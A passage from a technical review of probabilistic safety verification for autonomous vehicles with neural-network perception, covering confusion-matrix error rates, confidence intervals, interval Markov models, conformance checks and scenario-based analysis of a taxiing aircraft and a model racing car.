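which the paper misprints as 0.895. If all ten reports had to be correct, the probability would be only 0.017. Counting every mistake as a failure would thus overstate the danger, but a network that is right two times out of three still leaves the car failing to stop in 91 per cent of cases. At lower speeds the car has more chances to recover from a mistake, and the probability of stopping rises.

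Developers of safety-critical detectors often favour recall, the share of actual pedestrians that the network reports, over precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. That choice is less obvious when the car must also avoid stopping needlessly. Badithela and colleagues give a formula for constructing a confusion matrix from the two scores. With precision and recall both at 0.9, the car's last decision before the crossing is wrong 10 per cent of the time when a pedestrian is waiting and 5 per cent of the time when only an object is there. If recall rises to 0.99 while precision falls to 0.7, the error rates become 1 and 21 per cent. Engineers can choose between such settings by calculating their effect on both requirements.

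The confusion matrix may also count the wrong things. A car stops for a group of pedestrians as soon as it detects one of them, so missing the others does no harm. Missing a pedestrian 80 metres away also matters less than missing one 8 metres away, because the car will have more chances to detect them. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre range of distance and replaces individual objects with statements relevant to the planner, such as "there is a pedestrian in this range".

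They tested an existing detector, YOLOv3, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Within 10 metres, it found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20 per cent). When they counted by image instead, it reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained at least one (27 per cent). Splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the calculated probability of meeting the requirements at low speeds, and counting statements instead of objects also raised it.

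Even so, the probability was only around 20 per cent for a car limited to the lowest speed. The detector had been trained on a different dataset, used a single camera and did not track objects between images. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 once the network detected more than 99 per cent of pedestrians. The model also assumes that nothing at the crossing moves, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out after the car has decided to continue.

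A simpler alternative is to weight detection errors by their likely danger. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) rates each object by its distance, orientation and relative speed, and gives detectors more credit for finding the most critical ones. It compares nine detectors on nuScenes. In several settings, the detectors that ranked best under the usual score were not preferable for safety. Like the score in *EPSM*, this ranking needs no model of the controller, but it does not give the probability that a car will crash.

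### Designing the controller for the measured errors

The taxiing study takes the controller as given. If the failure probability is too high, engineers can improve the network or change how the controller responds to it. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for a controller suited to the measured error rates. The taxiing study builds on DeepDECS.

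DeepDECS starts with a Markov model of the system under perfect perception that leaves the controller's choices open. It then adds the network's reports, with probabilities from confusion matrices. In the new model, the true situation determines whether an accident happens, but the controller can base its choices only on the report and other information available to it.

The expanded version, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), applies this to a mobile robot that may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or proceed. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision, and should otherwise be safe and fast.

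DeepDECS can also run checks on the network during operation and count the errors separately for inputs that pass and inputs that fail. One check is whether the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. Of 49,000 test inputs, 28,843 passed. In the robot's model, the other machine is on a collision course in a quarter of encounters. Combining this with the published counts gives the risk behind each report:

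| Network's report | Confidence check | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| collision | passed | 82% |
| collision | failed | 46% |
| clear | failed | 9.6% |
| clear | passed | 1.8% |

The check lets the controller distinguish between "clear" reports, so the robot can wait unless the report is "clear" and the check has passed. In the model, a robot that does this collides at about 1.2 per cent of waypoints and waits 0.8 times per waypoint on average. To get the same collision risk without the check, the robot would have to wait after every "collision" report and a randomly chosen 83 per cent of "clear" reports. It would then wait 2.5 times per waypoint on average, about three times as often. These figures assume that the chance of a collision course is the same after each wait.

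DeepDECS finds such controllers by trying many combinations of waiting probabilities. With one check, there are four probabilities to choose, and varying each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 combinations. PRISM calculates the collision risk and journey time for each. DeepDECS discards combinations that miss the 0.9 requirement, along with any for which another combination is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

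For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers as if the network were always correct. The resulting collision risks and journey times typically differed from those predicted during design. In the robot simulations, DeepDECS produced better controllers with one check than with none, and the best controllers with two. The second check tests whether small changes to the input would alter the network's answer.

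An additional check provably cannot make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. Another theorem shows that any requirement a controller can meet with an imperfect network can also be met with perfect perception, but the reverse does not hold. So if the perfect-perception model has no acceptable controller, there is no point in looking for one that works with the real network.

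DeepDECS has also produced controllers that keep drivers attentive in partly automated cars, using a network trained on data from a study with human drivers. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), computes a new controller while the robot operates, using error rates from an updated network.

### What a probability adds, and what it gives up

TaxiNet does not pass the worst-case analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues, but neither would a network that almost never returns a forbidden estimate. The probability of failure distinguishes the two. Engineers can compare it with a permitted failure rate, such as the one for the no-entry-sign detector, and use it to compare networks, controllers and proposed improvements even when none is perfectly safe.

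The result applies only to the network whose errors the engineers measured, whereas a weakest assumption applies to any network. If the engineers retrain their network, they need a new confusion matrix and a new calculation.

The probabilistic model also assigns probability zero to any mistake that never occurred in the test set. For example, TaxiNet did not report a left heading as "right" in any of 2,101 images. If the true rate of this mistake were 1 in 2,000, about a third of test sets of this size would still contain no example of it. The mistake would add roughly 4 in 100,000 to the two-step risk. That is negligible beside 0.0098, but it would exceed the limit for a system that may fail only once in a million runs. A worst-case analysis includes the mistake whether or not anyone has observed it.

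The result also holds only while conditions match those in the test images. Even then, the measured rates have a margin of error, and the chain does not model any tendency for mistakes to persist from one image to the next. A single table averages over good and bad conditions, so an aircraft taxiing at night may be in much more danger than the result suggests. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by building a separate table for each environmental condition.

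## How far can the computed probabilities be trusted?

The model checker calculated a 47 per cent chance of failure within 29 movements for the taxiing aircraft. The arithmetic is exact, but the error rates used in it may be wrong for the real aircraft. Researchers have proposed remedies for each source of error, and some work much better than others.

### Error rates from a finite test set

Even if a mistake never occurred in the test set, a confidence limit shows how common it could be. For example, TaxiNet's output was never right of centre for the 398 test images taken from far left of the centre line. If the true rate of this mistake were 0.75 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 398 images. The data therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below 0.75 per cent.

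An aircraft that is far left and heading straight leaves the taxiway if it turns left. In the model, the controller tells an aircraft in this position to turn left with probability 0.8 per cent. If the unobserved mistake occurred at a rate of 0.75 per cent, that probability would be about 1.3 per cent. The total risk would rise only slightly, because the aircraft in this model rarely drifts far left.

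The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count. If a network made a certain mistake k times in n images, the interval with confidence 1 − α has these limits:

- the lower limit is the error rate at which k or more mistakes would have probability α/2;
- the upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would have probability α/2.

TaxiNet misclassified a right heading as "left" in 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7 per cent (95 per cent interval about 9 to 12 per cent). When there are no errors in n images (k = 0), the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For 398 images, the upper limit is 0.92 per cent, slightly above the earlier figure because only half of α applies to the upper limit.

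The bound depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, which the lane-keeping study used, would show only that the rate in the 398 images is below 6.1 per cent. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found in *What Are the Odds?* that most model checkers that learn from samples relied on this inequality. They achieved the same precision with up to a hundred times fewer samples by using better intervals and more of the model's structure.

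Each entry in a table has its own interval, which may miss the true rate, so the union bound applies again. Dividing α equally among the 34 entries of the taxiing tables raises the upper limit for the unobserved mistake from 0.75 to 1.6 per cent.

Engineers often add images and recalculate until the intervals are narrow enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because every recalculation is another chance to be wrong. Confidence sequences are intervals that remain valid however often they are recalculated. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that their tool, which uses such sequences, needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

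### From error rates to the failure probability

Engineers need an interval for the probability that the vehicle fails. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated one for the taxiing aircraft with a tool called FACT. FACT replaces every measured probability with a symbol and derives a formula for the failure probability. It then searches for the formula's smallest and largest values with every symbol inside its confidence interval.

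The formula grows quickly with the number of steps. FACT produced intervals at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent, but only up to a horizon of 4, which allows three movements of the aircraft. Computations for longer horizons did not finish within two hours.

Even these results left out every mistake absent from the test set. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that each such mistake should have its own symbol, but the extra symbols made the calculation too slow. In one comparison, FACT took 141 seconds with them and 6 seconds without.

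They justified the omission by showing that it hardly changed the interval for heading errors at a horizon of 3. That horizon allows only two movements, and the aircraft needs both to get far left or far right. Images from there first affect the result at the third movement, so the comparison could not show whether the mistake missing from the 398 images matters.

FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. For an event with a probability on the order of one in a million, the confidence intervals did not consistently widen as the confidence level rose, as they should. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation program FACT uses is the cause. Safety limits for aircraft are often around one in a million or lower.

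Sampling error is moderate for the mistakes that did occur. The estimated risk of a heading error within two steps is 0.0098, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives a range of about 0.008 to 0.011.

### Interval Markov decision processes

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) gives each move a range of probabilities and needs no algebraic formula. The model checker works backwards from the error state as before, using in each round the least favourable probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1.

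Suppose a vehicle can move to three states, from which its chances of failing are 1, 5 and 50 per cent. The measured probabilities of these moves are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, so the chance of failing is 4.9 per cent. Now suppose these probabilities could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.4, and 0 to 0.1. The checker first sets each probability to its lower limit, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. It then raises the probability of the most dangerous move to its upper limit of 0.1 and that of the next most dangerous to 0.4, which uses up the remainder. The chance of failing is then 7.5 per cent, the highest value the ranges permit.

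The model also contains choices without probabilities. For example, the same command may take a vehicle to different cells depending on where it is in its current cell, and the checker again uses the worst case.

The checker can choose new probabilities at every step, so the result also covers error rates that vary during a run, as long as they stay within the ranges. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses this interpretation in a related model so that its guarantee does not depend on one fixed table of error rates.

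### Error rates that vary within a cell

Counting mistakes gives the average error rate in a cell, but the rate at a particular point in the cell may be quite different. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study this with a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. In their synthetic test, the probability of detecting the obstacle from x metres away is

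1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

The true rate falls from 62 per cent at 30 metres to 38 per cent at 40 metres. If engineers treat that stretch as one cell, collecting more images narrows the confidence interval to near 50 per cent, until it excludes the true rates at both ends.

Cleaveland and colleagues correct for it in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into cells and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for each, sharing α among all the cells.
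2. Fit a logistic curve, which estimates how the detection rate changes with distance, to the whole dataset.
3. Lower the bottom of each interval and raise the top by the amount the curve changes across the cell.

Smaller cells need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider.

The team tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO11 object detector. They recorded 181,000 images during 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second and used them to build the models. In another 500 runs, the braking system controlled the car, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs.

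Models that treated the measured detection rates as exact gave ranges that never contained the true probability of a safe run, whatever the cell width. Models with confidence intervals but no widening were reliable only for small cells. The full method gave a correct range for every width tested, but in the synthetic test its ranges were very wide when the cells were large.

The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each cell as the true detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests. The calculation of the intervals also assumes that the images are independent, but each approach supplied about 360 images, and neighbouring ones look alike, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate.

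Dividing positions into cells also weakens the assumption that probabilities depend only on the current state. An aircraft that has just drifted out of the centre class is close to the boundary, where the network is more likely to report "centre". The confusion matrix averages over the whole class, so it may understate the chance of a mistake when the aircraft needs to correct its course. Smaller cells reduce this effect.

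### Mistakes that persist

The Markov chain, like the per-image requirement for the no-entry-sign detector, assumes that mistakes in successive images are independent. Suppose a car takes three images as it approaches an obstacle, misses the obstacle in 10 per cent of images on average, and crashes only if it misses it in all three. The table shows how the risk of a crash depends on how often one miss follows another.

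| Chance of a miss after a miss | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

The confusion matrix is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10. Collecting more separate images doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 10 per cent more precise.

The taxiing aircraft's two-step risk of 0.0098 is uncertain for the same reason, since it assumes that the two mistaken right turns are independent. If conditions that cause the second mistake always cause the first one too, the risk rises to 0.0368, the probability of the second mistake alone. If the two mistakes occur only in different conditions, the risk falls to zero. Persistence can therefore change the two-step risk far more than sampling error does.

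Driving experiments suggest that the duration of perception failures matters in practice. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car follows another vehicle that its perception system sometimes fails to detect. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 per cent and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect than the detection rate.

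*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likewise predicts that a system that overestimates the distance to an obstacle at one moment will tend to do so at the next. A safety case in *The missing link* (2021) defines dangerous errors as sequences of mistakes rather than single ones. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle may get that vehicle's speed wrong and turn left in front of it. The formula relating single mistakes to such sequences can differ between conditions, because rain may cause several mistakes in a row.

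One remedy is to add the previous result to the chain's state, so that the model has one error rate after a correct estimate and another after a mistake. Engineers would need labelled image sequences to measure these rates, and the model would need more states. Separate tables for each scenario help when the errors share a lasting cause such as darkness. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by treating each complete run as one sample.

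An IMDP covers persistent errors only if its ranges include the error rate that applies after earlier mistakes. In the example above, the upper limit would have to be at least 50 per cent in every row but the first. The upper limit of a Clopper-Pearson interval around the average of 10 per cent would be far below that.

### Checking the model in a new environment

The taxiing study assumes that the distribution of images never changes. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways it can change. A new controller takes the vehicle to different states but leaves the error rates in each state the same, so engineers can reuse the table, which is an advantage over conformal prediction. If the cells are large, however, the new controller may also change where in each cell the vehicle tends to be, and so change the cell's error rates. New weather or a new site can change the error rates in each state.

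Peper and colleagues have developed a method for testing whether a model still applies after such a change. It has three steps:

1. Abstraction: place the vehicle in every cell, record the network's estimates, and calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals for their probabilities. Use the controller and the dynamics to find the possible next cells. The result is an IMDP.
2. Verification: use the model checker PRISM to calculate the lowest probability, 1 − β, with which the system meets its requirement.
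3. Validation: record labelled runs in the new environment and calculate the confidence, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the ranges of the IMDP.

Abstraction and verification together give a nested guarantee for the original environment:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is about the vehicle's future runs, and the outer one is about the data used to build the model. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, at least 95 per cent of possible datasets would lead to a correct claim that the vehicle is safe in at least 99 per cent of runs. The remaining datasets could lead to a false claim, and engineers can't tell which kind of dataset they have. A smaller α makes a false claim less likely but widens the ranges, which lowers the probability of safety that can be guaranteed.

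The validation step is Bayesian. For each cell, Peper and colleagues first treat all possible sets of error rates as equally likely, then update those probabilities with new data. Starting this way amounts to adding one to the count of every class of estimate. In their example, a cell has 11 classes. Four of them occur 3, 7, 11 and 7 times in the new data, and the other seven never occur. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of error rates, with parameters 4, 8, 12 and 8 for the observed classes and 1 for each of the others. A program draws many sets of error rates from this distribution and calculates the share that fit within the cell's ranges.

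The starting belief has a strong influence when data are scarce. In this example, the seven classes that never occurred still have 18 per cent of the expected probability. A cell with few new images can therefore receive a low score even if nothing has changed.

If the new environment's error rates lie within the ranges, the safety bound holds there too. Peper and colleagues therefore claim, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Unlike α, γ is a degree of belief that depends on the uniform starting point.

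### Results for the waypoint task

The first test is a simulation without images. An agent starts at (0, 0) in a square 12 units wide and has to get within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in under 100 steps, without hitting the barriers at the far edges. It receives its own exact position but a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position, and the noise decreases as the agent gets closer to the waypoint.

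Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. The resulting IMDP has about 16,000 transitions and took two minutes to build. With α = 0.05, it guarantees a success probability of at least 0.69 from (0, 0) and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

For the validation test, they added a constant shift to the estimates and recorded 1,000 runs in each environment. The table gives the unshifted results and three of the ten shifted ones.

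| Shift | Successful runs | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The score separates these cases perfectly, but they are easy to separate. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as different only if its success rate was clearly below the IMDP's lower bound, which was 58 per cent in this test. They left out smaller shifts because they could not label them conclusively. So the results do not show whether the check would detect a change that lowers the success rate from 100 to, say, 80 per cent.

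The validation runs can also be used to bound the success rate directly. If all 1,000 runs succeed, a Clopper-Pearson interval gives 99 per cent confidence that the success rate in that environment is at least 99.5 per cent. This bound is much stronger than the IMDP's 58 per cent and needs no model. The IMDP is more useful when engineers want to examine other starting points or a new controller without repeating the runs.

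The bound also depends heavily on cell size. In a separate comparison, it was 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide, 0.695 with cells 0.75 units wide and 0.9998 with cells 0.5 units wide. The low values come mainly from the coarse model, since the agent almost always succeeds. Conformance was 0.46, 0.31 and 0.41 for the same cell sizes, so finer cells improved the safety bound without making the model fit better.

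### Results for Mountain Car

The second test uses the Mountain Car task described earlier, with random noise added to the images. Peper and colleagues divided the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 cells and took 100 images in each. Building the IMDP, which has about 23,000 transitions, took five minutes. The car must reach the goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps.

The guaranteed success probability is 0.9991 both from position 0.2 with speed 0.07 and from position 0.3 with speed 0.06. But the car's maximum speed is 0.07, so it reaches the goal from either state in about four steps. These results do not cover gaining speed, which is the difficult part of the task. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their models become too large or too conservative for systems with non-linear dynamics and controllers.

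For this task, they compared the model only with new data that had the same level of noise. The only evidence that the check can recognise a changed environment therefore comes from the waypoint task, which does not use a camera.

In both tasks, every recorded trajectory was possible in the IMDP. This supports the way the model connects the cells, but it does not test its probability ranges.

### Do the ranges hold in every cell at once?

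The nested guarantee requires the ranges to contain the true probabilities in all cells simultaneously. The published algorithm divides α by the number of estimate classes, so the ranges within one cell all contain their true probabilities with joint confidence 1 − α. It does not also divide α by the number of cells.

With α = 0.05 and 576 cells, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole model, because the cells' permitted chances of failure add up to far more than 1. Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, so fewer than 5 per cent of cells may have a faulty range. But even if each cell had a 1 per cent chance of a faulty range, independently of the others, the chance that all 576 ranges were correct would be 0.3 per cent.

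Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by dividing α among all pairs of states and estimates. Cleaveland and colleagues divide it among all their cells, which is enough because each cell has only one detection rate.

The correction would require only about twice as many images to keep the limits equally tight. In the Mountain Car model, if an estimate never occurs in a cell's 100 images, dividing α = 0.05 by the 11 estimate classes gives an upper limit of 5.9 per cent for its probability. Dividing by all 11,088 pairs of cells and estimates raises this limit to 12.2 per cent. About 214 images per cell would bring it back to 5.9 per cent.

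Another gap is that the algorithm calculates ranges only for estimates that occurred in the data, so it leaves out unobserved mistakes, as the FACT analysis does. An estimate with a true probability of 1 per cent would be missing from the data of 37 per cent of cells with 100 images each. The formula for a count of zero would supply the missing ranges. The ranges also do not account for changes within a cell, which would require a correction like the one by Cleaveland and colleagues.

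Because of these gaps, the procedure does not justify the stated confidence of 1 − α. The reported safety bounds are not necessarily too high, though. In the waypoint task, they were well below the observed success rate, and one faulty range would probably change little.

### What the median leaves out

The validation step produces a separate confidence for every cell. Peper and colleagues use the median as the score for the whole system because cells with little data receive low scores whether or not the environment has changed, and the median is insensitive to such outliers.

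However, the theorem requires the error rates in all cells to lie within their ranges. With a median of 0.78, the confidence could still be zero in almost half the cells. For example, if the new environment had glare only near the barriers, the score could stay high while the agent crashed regularly.

Peper and colleagues call the minimum confidence over all cells the conservative alternative and present the theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative method. Even the minimum is too optimistic, because the chance that all cells fit is at most the chance that the worst one does, and usually much smaller. The method updates its belief about each cell separately, so the confidence for the whole model is the product of the cells' confidences. With 576 cells at 0.78 each, the product is about 10⁻⁶². Every cell would need a confidence of about 0.9999 for the product to reach 0.94.

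The median is therefore useful as a warning, but 1 − median can't replace γ in the guarantee. Peper and colleagues suggest that future work focus the check on the states that carry the most probability in the verification, which would avoid collecting data for cells the vehicle rarely visits. Engineers with enough labelled data from the new environment could also use it to recalculate the ranges and rerun the model checker, which would make the conformance score unnecessary.

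## What happens when conditions change during operation?

Conditions such as bright light usually last for a while and then change. For example, an aircraft may taxi in sunlight for several minutes and then enter the shadow of a terminal. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues give each condition its own table and calculate the risk over a sequence of conditions.

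When TaxiNet's test images were split into a bright set and a dark set, the network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The table shows how often the network gave four of the possible estimates for an aircraft on the centre line.

| Actual heading and light | Centre, straight | Centre, heading left | Centre, heading right | Left, straight |
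|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight, bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| straight, dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| right, bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| right, dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |

In the dark, the network classifies a straight heading as "left" more often than as "straight", and it classifies most right headings as "straight". In the single-table analysis, these two errors send the aircraft over the right-hand edge. The divided data show that both occur mainly in dark images.

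These tables also count position and heading together, so the model no longer has to assume that the two errors are independent.

### Scenarios and their summaries

A scenario is a pair (e, H), where e is an environment condition and H is the number of steps it lasts. The taxiing study uses two scenarios, 20 steps in bright light and 20 steps in the dark.

Each condition has its own Markov chain, built from its table, the controller and the dynamics. Raising the chain's one-step matrix to the power H gives the probabilities for the whole scenario. Watson and colleagues store them as a summary (A, b):

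- A(s, s′) is the probability that a vehicle starting in state s ends the scenario in state s′ without having failed;
- b(s) is the probability that a vehicle starting in state s fails at some point during the scenario.

For the taxiing aircraft, A is a 15 × 15 matrix and b has 15 entries. If the starting state is uncertain, a row vector x gives the probability of each possible starting state. The risk is then x·b, and xA gives the probabilities of the safe end states.

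Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(A₁, b₁) followed by (A₂, b₂) = (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The vehicle either fails in the first scenario, with the probabilities in b₁, or survives it, ends in some state and fails from that state in the second scenario, with the probabilities in A₁b₂.

In an example from the study with two safe states, the rows of A are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), and b is (0.2, 0.1). Running this scenario twice gives a matrix with rows (0.40, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.53) and a failure vector of (0.34, 0.21). A vehicle that starts in the first state therefore has a 34 per cent chance of failing within two rounds.

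Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for the taxiing system and 361 seconds for a model racing car, the study's other example. They only have to be computed once, and any sequence can then be analyzed using only matrix multiplications. Repeated doubling gives the summary of 64 scenarios in six multiplications. Without summaries, PRISM took 482 seconds for 64 bright scenarios but only 7 seconds for two, so the summaries save time only if engineers examine long sequences or many different ones.

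### From a start to a risk, and back

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities of the starting states, but they may be able to limit them. The forward analysis finds the worst start within such limits. It is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

maximise x·b, subject to x·aᵢ ≤ θᵢ for every limit i, x ≥ 0, and the entries of x adding up to 1.

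Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and nothing is known about the other starts. Over two bright scenarios, the risk is 0.009 from the centre line and 0.221 from the most dangerous state, far right and heading right. The program puts the remaining 0.1 on that state, which gives

0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 ≈ 0.030.

Almost three quarters of this risk comes from the one start in ten that may be badly placed.

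The table gives the worst-case risk over two scenarios totaling 40 steps. In the last column, the aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting in one of the three middle position classes, at any permitted heading.

| Sequence | Start on the line, heading straight | Start near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
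| dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The last row uses a single table for all images, as if the light changed at random from one image to the next. Its result is close to the average over bright and dark days. Judging from the accuracies, about 43 per cent of the images seem to be bright, and weighting the bright-bright and dark-dark results by that share gives about 0.33. This average does not show that the risk is 18 times as high in the dark as in bright light. An operator who saw only the pooled figure might ground the aircraft altogether, although restricting it to daylight would remove most of the danger.

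The pooled risk is also lower than the earlier model's 47 per cent for 29 movements. One likely reason is that the earlier model assumed independence.

The order of the conditions also matters. An aircraft that starts in a bad position may fail at once in the dark, but if it starts in bright light, it can recover before dark.

The study's third column, for starts on the far right, appears to be mislabelled. It lists a risk of 0.613 for two dark scenarios, but elsewhere the study reports a risk of 0.829 for a single dark scenario that starts on the far right, heading right. The column's values fit a start on the far left.

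The backward analysis takes a permitted risk ε and returns every start x whose risk, x·b, is at most ε. With a limit of 0.05 over two bright scenarios, seven of the 15 states are acceptable if the aircraft is certain to start there. In these states, the aircraft is either in the centre class at any heading, or one class to either side and not heading away from the line. For a single dark scenario, the lowest risk from any state is 0.265, so no start would meet the limit.

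### Three rules for sequences

Both analyses require engineers to fix the sequence in advance. To cover sequences that nobody can predict, Watson and colleagues use statements of the form

{φ} C {ψ} {ε}.

Here C is a summary, and φ and ψ are conditions on the probabilities of the vehicle's states. The statement holds if, whenever the probabilities of the vehicle's starting states satisfy φ, the vehicle fails with probability at most ε and the probabilities of its end states, given that it has not failed, satisfy ψ.

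Three rules combine such statements:

- Sequence: if {φ} C {ψ} {ε} and {φ′} C′ {ψ′} {ε′} hold, and ψ implies φ′, then {φ} CC′ {ψ′} {1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)}.
- Repetition: if {φ} C {φ} {ε} holds, then {φ} Cᵏ {φ} {1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ} for every k.
- Any order: if {φ} Cᵢ {φ} {ε} holds for each of the scenarios C₁ to Cₘ, then every sequence of k of them, in any order and with any repetitions, fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

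The sequence rule works because the vehicle survives the first scenario with probability at least 1 − ε and then starts the next one in a condition for which ε′ applies. In the other two rules, φ is an invariant, so a vehicle that survives one scenario satisfies the condition required to start the next, and the same argument applies at every transition.

The two-state example shows how this works. Let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The risk is 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is highest at the start (0.7, 0.3):

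0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17.

The study gives the bound as 0.15 in both the preprint and the authors' copy of the conference paper, but this start exceeds it. The correct value is 0.17.

To check that φ is an invariant, consider the two extreme starts. Among the vehicles that survive one round from (0.7, 0.3), the state probabilities are (0.58, 0.42). From (0.3, 0.7), they are (0.37, 0.63). All other permitted starts lead to values in between, so φ still holds after the round. The repetition rule then limits the risk over two rounds to

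1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.311.

The exact risk from (0.7, 0.3) is 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.301. The bound is slightly too high because it assumes the worst permitted start in both rounds, while runs that survive the first round start the second from a safer position.

For larger models, the study searches for a suitable φ. The search begins with a value of ε, and φ contains every start whose risk is at most ε in each scenario. The Z3 solver then checks whether the survivors of every scenario satisfy φ again. If they do not, the search repeats with a higher ε.

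The check can succeed without proving anything, because φ may exclude every start. This happens in the dark taxiing scenario when ε is below 0.265, since no start has a risk below that value. For ε from 0.27 to 0.30, the check fails.

### When the any-order bound is informative

For arbitrary sequences of bright and dark taxiing, the search succeeded with ε = 0.306. The resulting bounds grow quickly:

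| Number of scenarios | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

After five scenarios, or 100 steps, the guarantee is only that the aircraft has at least a 16 per cent chance of still being on course.

The published results imply that an aircraft starting on the line and heading straight has a risk of 0.50 to 0.52 over two dark scenarios. The bound of 0.52 is therefore nearly exact for that sequence, so the rule itself is not the main cause of the high figures above. The bound is much too high for a mostly bright sequence, because the rule uses the same ε for every scenario. If engineers know how many scenarios can be dark, they can get a lower bound by applying the sequence rule with a separate ε for each condition.

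With only bright scenarios, the repetition rule applies with ε = 0.01, and the bound is about 0.10 after ten scenarios and 0.47 after 64. For any positive ε, the bound approaches 1 as the number of scenarios grows, so it is informative only for a limited number of them.

The exception is ε = 0, when the bound stays at zero for sequences of any length. Watson and colleagues found such a case for their racing car on straight track. There, φ holds for the starting states from which the car cannot fail in a straight segment, and the car always leaves the segment in a state where φ holds again.

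### A racing car on unknown tracks

A scenario can also describe a place. The study's other example is an idealised model of a one-tenth-scale racing car, with separate scenarios for straight, left-turn and right-turn track segments. The car moves on a grid with eight possible headings. At each step, it can keep its heading or turn 45 degrees. It fails if it hits a wall or does not reach the end of a segment within 30 steps.

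A small neural network estimates the car's state from 21 simulated LiDAR distances. Watson and colleagues trained it on 1,000 simulated scans for each state in each segment and measured its error rates on a separate set made the same way. With perfect estimates, the controller can drive any sequence of segments if the car starts facing straight ahead, so all the calculated failures from such starts come from perception errors.

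The table gives the worst-case risk for several tracks with four segments. The car always starts facing roughly forward and is in the stated position with probability at least 0.9.

| Track | Start in the middle | Start near the middle | Start to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| four left turns | 0.338 | 0.586 | 0.804 |
| four right turns | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| four straights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
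| right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.513 |
| right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.203 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that a clockwise loop may be acceptable, but that engineers should improve the car's left turns before it drives counterclockwise.

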